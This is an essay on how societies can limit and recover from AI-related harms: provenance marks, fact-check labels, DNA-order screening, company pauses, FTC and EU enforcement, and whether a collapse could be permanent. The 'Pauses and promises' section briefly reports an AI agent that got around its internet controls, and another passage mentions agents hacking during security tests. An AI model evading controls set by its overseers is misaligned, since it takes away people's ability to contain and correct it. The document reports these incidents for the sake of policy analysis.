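People can limit the damage from false content by marking where it came from or by correcting it. The main standard for provenance marks, Content Credentials, attaches to a picture or video a signed record of which camera or program made it and how it was edited. AI companies can also hide a watermark in the images their models produce.

These marks help only if websites keep them and show them to users. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description. Someone who wants to deceive people can also use a program that adds no mark. Provenance may therefore be more useful for proving that something is genuine than for exposing fakes. A photographer can use a signed original to answer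 a politician who calls the picture a fake, although most genuine pictures still have no such record.

Fact-checkers' warnings have better evidence behind them. Martel and Rand combined the results of 21 experiments on more than 14,000 Americans and found that a warning label reduced belief in a false headline by about 28% and willingness to share it by about 25%. The labels also worked on the people who trusted fact-checkers least, though less well. But fact-checkers can't check everything, and Pennycook and colleagues found that labelling some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate.

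Corrections also tend to arrive late. Slaughter and colleagues studied Community Notes, short corrections that users of X write and vote on. Once a note appeared, reposts of the misleading post fell by about 46%. Over the whole life of the post, the reduction was only about 12%, which suggests how much of the sharing came before the note:

0.12 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 0.26

About three-quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared. AI could draft corrections faster, but if people have to agree on a note before anyone sees it, faster drafting will remove only part of the delay.

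None of this repairs the loss of local reporters, or of the public answers that programmers no longer write.

### Biology: screening and early warning

Companies that make custom DNA can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify who the customer is. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend improving this screening because it works whether or not the customer used AI. It is also one of the few defences that can stop an attack before any harm occurs.

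In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned proteins could get past common screening software. The team worked with the software's makers on a fix before publishing, and the improved tools caught about 97% of the designs most likely to be dangerous. The defenders had time to do this because they found the weakness first. It is harder to make screening cover every buyer. A 2024 American framework, for example, applied only to federally funded research.

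If prevention fails, the damage depends heavily on how soon someone notices the outbreak. Suppose that infections double every three days. A response that begins two weeks earlier then faces far fewer infections:

2^(14/3) ≈ 25 times fewer

Testing sewage is one way to gain that time, because infected people can shed a virus before they see a doctor, or without ever becoming ill. In 2022 British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone there was known to have been paralysed, and health officials offered all children aged one to nine an extra vaccine dose. But early warning helps only if governments act on it. Chinese scientists published the genetic code of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and many countries did little until March. The first widely tested vaccines took most of the year, which was extremely fast by historical standards but too slow to prevent millions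 of deaths.

### Pauses and promises

After the incidents of 2026, AI companies slowed some of their work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, as *Path to Astra* explains. In September, after an agent got around its internet controls, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped much of its other work with them. By late November it had released two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, so any delay was short.

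A pause gives staff time to fix the controls, but the company itself decides when to pause and when the problem is fixed, and outsiders can't easily check. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this with the nuclear test ban of 1963, which covered only tests that other countries could detect from a distance. A data centre that is training a new model looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions.

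In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a partial solution in which independent evaluators would work inside each leading AI company with much the same access as employees. OpenAI has since introduced evaluators whom Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded". How much they add will depend on what they can see and whether they can publish bad news without the company's permission.

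On 29 September, leaders of six technology companies signed an accord at the White House. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board to oversee safety, but it has no legal force. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission until January 2025, is sceptical of such promises. In *Slippery slop*, she recalls that Meta set up similar schemes from about 2018, and that jury trials later revealed it had concealed evidence of harm to children and teenagers. She argues that laws on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices already apply to AI companies, and that officials should enforce them.

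### What is legally binding

The FTC, which enforces American consumer protection law, is investigating along those lines. News of its inquiry came the day after the accord (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). Two weeks later the agency ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents, and it confirmed the orders to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (The News International, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). The FTC also plans to question senior executives under oath.

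The companies must answer these demands, but the FTC hasn't yet accused either of breaking the law. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable if agents they instruct in a security test go on to hack someone. He also sits on the White House's AI task force, which seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The day before the subpoenas, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

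The European Union has broader powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

| Response | Does it bind the companies? | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
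| Company pauses | No | Delay work until the company decides to resume |
| White House accord | No | Put public pressure on companies that break their promises |
| FTC demands | Yes | Obtain documents and testimony, which could lead to a lawsuit |
| Lawsuit by eight states | Only if the states win or the parties settle | Win penalties or a court order |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Make developers report on risks and serious incidents |
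| EU AI Act | Yes | Fine developers, or restrict and withdraw models |

Most of the binding measures work slowly. An investigation or lawsuit can take years, and by then the companies will have replaced the models involved several times. These measures can still make the next accident less likely if companies expect to pay for it.

A federal safety law would be quicker to apply to new models, but Congress would have to pass it first. In the November 2026 elections, Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 of the 435 House seats, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. President Trump opposes binding rules and can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks narrower measures,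 such as mandatory incident reporting and whistleblower protections, might win that much support.

### Who pays for resilience?

Societies rarely adapt to a new danger without deliberate effort. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) gives the example of pedestrian deaths in Britain, which rose and later fell, partly because of planned measures.

The second *International AI Safety Report* found that attempts to build resilience to AI harms have been uneven and largely untested. It also said that people invest too little in them because the benefits are spread widely. Suppose better security would cost a hospital $1 million, save the hospital $600,000 and save its patients and other hospitals $2 million. Society would gain $1.6 million overall, but the hospital would lose $400,000, so it has a financial reason not to invest.

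Governments could pay the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor think American governments have been slow to do so because resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. This is a serious weakness in their proposal, because resilience won't protect anyone if governments are too disorganised to build it.

Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, raise the fairness objection that talk of resilience can make a technology seem inevitable and leave everyone else to cope with it. They note that technology companies have used the word when arguing against regulation. Making companies liable for the harm they cause would answer part of this objection, because they would then have to pay for some of the repairs.

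*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) offers governments a more self-interested reason to spend the money. It argues that if damaging incidents become a permanent part of life with AI, a country's success will depend on how much of the benefit remains after losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

### Is anyone watching the total?

None of the responses in the table sets up the network of sector regulators that Kasirzadeh proposed. The FTC is looking at what particular companies did to consumers, and California's law counts catastrophic harm one incident at a time.

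The EU's law comes closest, because its definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to "society as a whole", and developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce such risks. But each developer assesses only its own models, so if ten companies each add a little to the same problem, all ten could honestly report a small risk. The law also requires reports of serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption to essential services, but a gradual loss of trust or skill would never trigger a report.

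Researchers have started to measure the other side of the problem, how well a society could cope. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, which Gandhi and colleagues published in 2025, scores a country's capacities under three headings:

- **Vulnerability:** conditions that leave it more exposed, such as poor public health.
- **Coping capacity:** what it can use to respond and recover straight after a shock, such as emergency services.
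- **Adaptive capacity:** longer-term measures that make future shocks rarer or less severe.

Gandhi and colleagues applied it to Australia. Simons and colleagues then adapted it to companies that supply AI agents, with Microsoft as the test case. A company increases vulnerability when its agents become part of essential services, because more people then suffer if the agents fail. It can increase coping capacity by giving customers tools that show when an agent has gone wrong, and adaptive capacity by publishing its failures so that others can avoid them.

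This is useful because the same product can both raise vulnerability and improve people's ability to cope, and a safety test of the model alone would show neither effect. But Simons and colleagues scored Microsoft from its public documents, which can show that a monitoring tool exists but not whether a hospital's night staff know how to use it.

A single assessment also can't show whether resilience is rising or falling. Researchers would have to score the same countries and companies every few years and compare the scores with how long real recoveries took. Country assessments would suit Kasirzadeh's purpose better because they could cover damage from every source, including those that no AI regulator is responsible for.

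## Could the damage be beyond recovery?

Measures of resilience indicate how well a country might get through a shock, and even a badly prepared country usually recovers eventually. A catastrophe is existential only if recovery fails everywhere and permanently. Nobody can directly test whether that could happen, because humanity has so far recovered from every catastrophe.

### Three kinds of permanent loss

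Ord's three kinds of existential catastrophe are extinction, a collapse without recovery, and a terrible condition that lasts. Very different things would have to happen for each one to occur.

To cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill every group of people on Earth, or leave so few survivors that they die out. In a 2020 study of whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, Luisa Rodriguez puts the smallest population that could repopulate the planet at 100 to 1,000 people. She adds that a smaller group wouldn't be certain to die out, but would be more exposed to inherited disease.

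For civilization to collapse permanently without extinction, something would have to keep the survivors from ever rebuilding. Deaths alone can't do this, because populations grow back. At 1% growth a year, one million people would become eight billion in about 900 years. The obstacle would have to stop the survivors' descendants in every region, however many times they tried to rebuild.

A terrible condition can last without killing anyone. For that to happen, something must keep it in place from one generation to the next, and there must be no outside country from which change could come. According to an entry on the EA Forum, Ord divides such dystopias by who wants them: nobody (undesired), some of the people living there (enforced), or most or all of them (desired).

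### The historical objection

Civilisations have collapsed many times, and humanity has carried on. Between about 1200 and 1150 BC, Mycenaean Greece and the Hittite empire fell, and Egypt and Assyria became much weaker. The western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century AD, and the city of Rome didn't regain its peak population until the 1930s. These examples come from a video script by A Happier World, based on a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* by the philosopher Will MacAskill.

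The script also describes the Black Death, which killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans in the fourteenth century. Europe's population took about two centuries to recover, but the plague did little lasting harm to the economy or technology. Estimates of the worldwide toll range from about a tenth of humanity in the script to perhaps a fifth in Undark's 2020 review of Ord's book.

Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world's tight connections could quickly turn a regional collapse into a global one, which she thinks never happened in the past. She gives COVID-19 as an example.

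COVID-19 is good evidence that harm can spread quickly, but it gives little reason to think that recovery would fail. World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and grew by about 6% the year after. Researchers in several countries used the virus's published genetic code to develop vaccines, and air transport, which had spread the virus, also delivered the doses.

Outside help also explains some of the fastest recoveries on record. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 killed about 140,000 people and at least partly destroyed 90% of the buildings. Within days the city had a limited train service and working water pumps, and it regained its earlier population within a decade. The survivors could draw on railways, food and engineers from the rest of Japan.

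This suggests a stronger version of Kasirzadeh's reply. After the western Roman Empire fell, scholars in Constantinople and Baghdad preserved Greek learning and added to it, and western Europeans later got much of it back from them. If every region collapsed at once, no outsiders could do this, and the survivors would have to rely on what they already had.

But a collapse would also break the links between regions. Once ships, banks and networks stopped working, a financial panic or a faulty software update in one region could no longer spread to another. Survivors would again live in separate groups with different weather, food and neighbours, so most later disasters would affect only some of them. Tight connections might therefore make a global collapse more likely without making it more permanent.

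Experts also disagree about how far a failure would spread. Rodriguez reports that some, including the author Lewis Dartnell and several researchers at Princeton University, think civilisation would probably collapse if half the population or even less died, because global supply systems are efficient but fragile. Most of the experts she spoke to thought essential systems might fail temporarily in some regions but were exceedingly unlikely to all fail worldwide. Neither group's opinion settles whether people could rebuild after a global failure.

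Modern societies might recover slowly because people today have little practice at living through a collapse. Riris and colleagues studied archaeological traces of populations over the past 30,000 years, and reported in *Nature* in 2024 that those with more frequent downturns recovered better from later ones. However, modern societies would have printed books and spare engines to help them recover, which those ancient populations lacked.

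### Boring apocalypses

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a chapter first published in 2018, gave the best-known account of how a civilisation could fall without a spectacular blow. They borrowed a formula from the study of natural disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the outside danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society, such as badly built houses. Exposure is the extent to which the hazard can reach that weakness, which depends on whether those houses are in an earthquake zone. If AI doubled a society's vulnerability, the risk would double even if AI created no new hazard.

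Liu and colleagues argue that researchers have concentrated on hazards and neglected weaknesses in society, including dependence on a few staple crops, identical equipment in essential services and public distrust of the authorities. They cite historical research suggesting that even a small shock can destabilise a weakened society. They call such collapses "boring" because they can be slow and have many interconnected causes.

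This supports the earlier stages of Kasirzadeh's argument, in which damage builds up until a modest event causes society to collapse. It offers little support for the last stage, because Liu and colleagues draw on past societies that fell while humanity as a whole survived, and those cases can't show how a collapse becomes permanent.

### Would survivors rebuild?

Rodriguez looked at three imaginary catastrophes that each cause civilisation to collapse, and judged how likely the survivors would be to die out within about a generation.

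| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage and severe climate change, such as nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage and temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

She thinks the population would have to fall to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors before extinction became more likely than not. These are one researcher's judgements, and she calls them a first step.

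She is optimistic mainly because survivors would have time to learn. In the mildest case, food and other goods left in shops and warehouses could keep some of them alive for one to ten years. One to two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and she expects more than 50 million of them would still have the land, tools and skills to feed themselves.

She also did a rough calculation. Suppose that eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and that each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is:

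0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000

As Rodriguez acknowledges, the result depends heavily on the groups surviving or dying independently. Suppose there is also a 1% chance of something that would kill every group, such as a disease that reaches them all. That raises the chance of extinction more than 30-fold, to slightly over 1%. So the disasters that matter most for extinction are those that can reach every group.

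Rebuilding is much harder than surviving, and Rodriguez's analysis doesn't cover it. A Happier World does, and expects survivors to rebuild industry even if 99% of people died. The remaining 80 million would be about as many people as lived in 2500 BC, but they would have machines to copy, libraries to read and probably some engineers and chemists. Even so, its script suggests that getting back to today's level could take centuries.

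There are several reasons for doubt:

- **Resources.** People have already dug up much of the coal that is easy to reach, and the script warns that survivors would find it extremely hard to industrialise without it. They would have some substitutes. Ruined cities contain huge amounts of refined metal, and Brazilian firms still make iron with charcoal from wood.
- **Skills.** In the 1840s the Franklin expedition, with more than 100 men, became stranded in the Arctic. They had good equipment but slowly died in a region where the Inuit lived by hunting. Survivors of a collapse might have similar trouble if everyone who knew how to run a chemical plant or breed crops died before teaching anyone else.
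- **Only one precedent.** Farming began independently in several parts of the world, but industrialisation began once, in Britain, and spread from there. It is therefore harder to be confident that it would happen again.
- **A second shock.** Rodriguez deliberately left out the possibility of another catastrophe during the recovery.

Natural disasters alone would probably not finish off the survivors. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated in 2019, from how long our species has existed, that the yearly chance of natural extinction is probably below 1 in 87,000. If rebuilding took 5,000 years, the total chance would be at most about:

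1 − (1 − 1/87,000)^5,000 ≈ 0.056, or 5.6%

The chance would be higher for a small, weakened population. People could also cause the second shock, for example by using weapons from before the collapse to fight over what was left. But if survivors fail to recover because of bad luck or bad leaders, their grandchildren can try again, whereas a shortage of coal or a ruined climate could make every attempt fail.

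Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), summarized it in a comment on the video script. He thinks that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though nobody can rule them out. He thinks the more important question is which ethics and politics would dominate the rebuilt world, because these could be much worse than today's. On that view, a recovery could succeed technically and still leave humanity in a lasting dystopia.

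### Four possible end points

Present AI could plausibly make four kinds of lasting disaster more likely, but in most of them it would be one contributor among several.

| End point | AI's part | Possible permanent loss | Step with the least evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Contributor | Collapse without recovery | The survivors never rebuild |
| Engineered pandemic | Contributor, perhaps a decisive one | Extinction or collapse without recovery | A disease reaches nearly every group of people |
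| Repression | Contributor | A terrible condition that lasts | The regime covers the world and never falls |
| Loss of reliable knowledge | Possibly the main cause | A terrible condition that lasts | Most fields decline and nobody can reverse it |

**Nuclear war.** AI could add to the danger of nuclear war by making a country fear losing its ability to strike back, or by giving leaders bad advice, as its inconsistent answers in simulated crises suggest. The underlying causes are the weapons and the rivalries between governments, which long predate modern AI. Liu and colleagues point out that governments already accept some risk of accidental war. The United States, for example, combines centralised launch authority with early-warning systems that can fail and plans that allow a launch on warning. This combination makes an accident more likely, but it also makes the threat to retaliate more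 believable. The economist Kenneth Boulding argued that weapons would not deter anyone if there were no chance of them going off.

The evidence that such a war could kill enormous numbers of people is fairly good, though it comes from computer models. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine. That would leave nearly three billion alive, well above the 800 million in Rodriguez's second case. She expects the climate effects to last a decade at most, after which survivors could return to ordinary farming. The least supported step in the argument is therefore the last, that billions of survivors and all their descendants would fail to rebuild.

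**Engineered pandemic.** Someone would have to want a pandemic and do the laboratory work, so AI would again be a contributor. Its contribution could be decisive if it supplied a skill the attacker lacked, but trials of AI's help with biology haven't shown that it can do this for a whole project. A contagious disease is more worrying than a war in one respect, because it can spread from one group of survivors to the next, so each group's survival depends more on what happens to the others.

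A pandemic would still have to reach islands, remote villages and people in hiding, and travel would drop sharply once people understood the danger. But Rodriguez notes that frightened groups might avoid one another for so long that each became too small to last. According to Undark, Ord doesn't expect even a severe pandemic to end civilisation, because enough people would survive to rebuild. A combination of disasters would be worse. Rodriguez's third case, with only 800,000 survivors, combines a severe nuclear winter or asteroid impact with biological weapons.

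### Lasting repression

Repressive governments have always needed many people to watch everyone else. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 staff and perhaps 180,000 informers in 1989, together roughly one for every 60 citizens. AI can do much of this work more cheaply, and without people who might come to doubt the regime. In a 2019 study, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention a newer tool, "affect recognition", which is supposed to read people's emotions from small movements of the face.

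Kasirzadeh cites research in which people changed their behaviour because they believed someone might be watching. A government could therefore suppress protest with an unreliable surveillance system if people believed it worked. If people stop criticising the government, they also find it harder to learn how many others are unhappy.

In Ord's terms, this would be an enforced dystopia, which the rulers want and most other people don't. But surveillance alone doesn't keep rulers in power. East Germany's regime fell despite its informers, and the Polish government whose agencies used spyware against its critics lost the 2023 election. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them, and popular uprisings about a tenth. AI can help a dictator watch ministers and generals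 too, but the people who run the surveillance system are also insiders.

A regime can also last a long time without lasting forever. Suppose that a regime has a 2% chance of falling each year. Its chance of surviving a century is:

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13, or 13%

If AI reduced a regime's yearly chance of falling to 0.2%, its chance of surviving a century would rise to 82%. Surviving that long would be a disaster for the people living under it, but its chance of surviving a thousand years would be only about 13%. To become permanent, the regime would have to bring the yearly risk almost to zero and keep it there through every succession, economic crisis and split among its leaders.

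For the damage to be beyond recovery, a repressive regime would also have to cover the whole world, or at least face no rival that could defeat it, shelter its exiles or show its citizens another way to live. One family has ruled North Korea since 1948, but people in other countries can still build something better. Present AI makes the first steps towards lasting repression easier, and there is good evidence that governments are taking them, but much weaker evidence for the step from a strong national regime to a permanent global one.

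Efforts to prevent one kind of catastrophe could make totalitarianism more likely. Liu and colleagues note that AI surveillance might catch someone trying to engineer a pandemic, but that a totalitarian government could use the same system to find its opponents. After a frightening attack, people might accept far more surveillance than they otherwise would, and find it hard to remove later.

### A lasting loss of knowledge

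AI would contribute most directly to a loss of reliable knowledge, as people relied on its advice and stopped adding to what everyone knows. No one has shown that knowledge has declined in any large field. The loss would be permanent only if it spread to most important fields while people either failed to notice or could no longer do anything about it.

Knowledge sometimes disappears. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice to prevent scurvy in 1795, but in the 1860s it switched to lime juice, which had much less vitamin C. Doctors lost track of why the old remedy had worked, and crews on polar expeditions got scurvy again. Researchers identified vitamin C only around 1930. Correcting the error took decades, but sick sailors were hard to ignore, and experiments eventually showed what was wrong. An error with less visible effects, for instance in how people understand their own history, could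 last longer.

A loss of knowledge might do most damage in combination with another disaster. If people came to depend on chatbots for instructions, a collapse that cut off electricity would take the instructions away when people needed them, and fewer people would remember how to manage without them. But a downloaded AI model that runs on a laptop with a solar panel might be one of the most useful things a survivor could own, for as long as the laptop worked.
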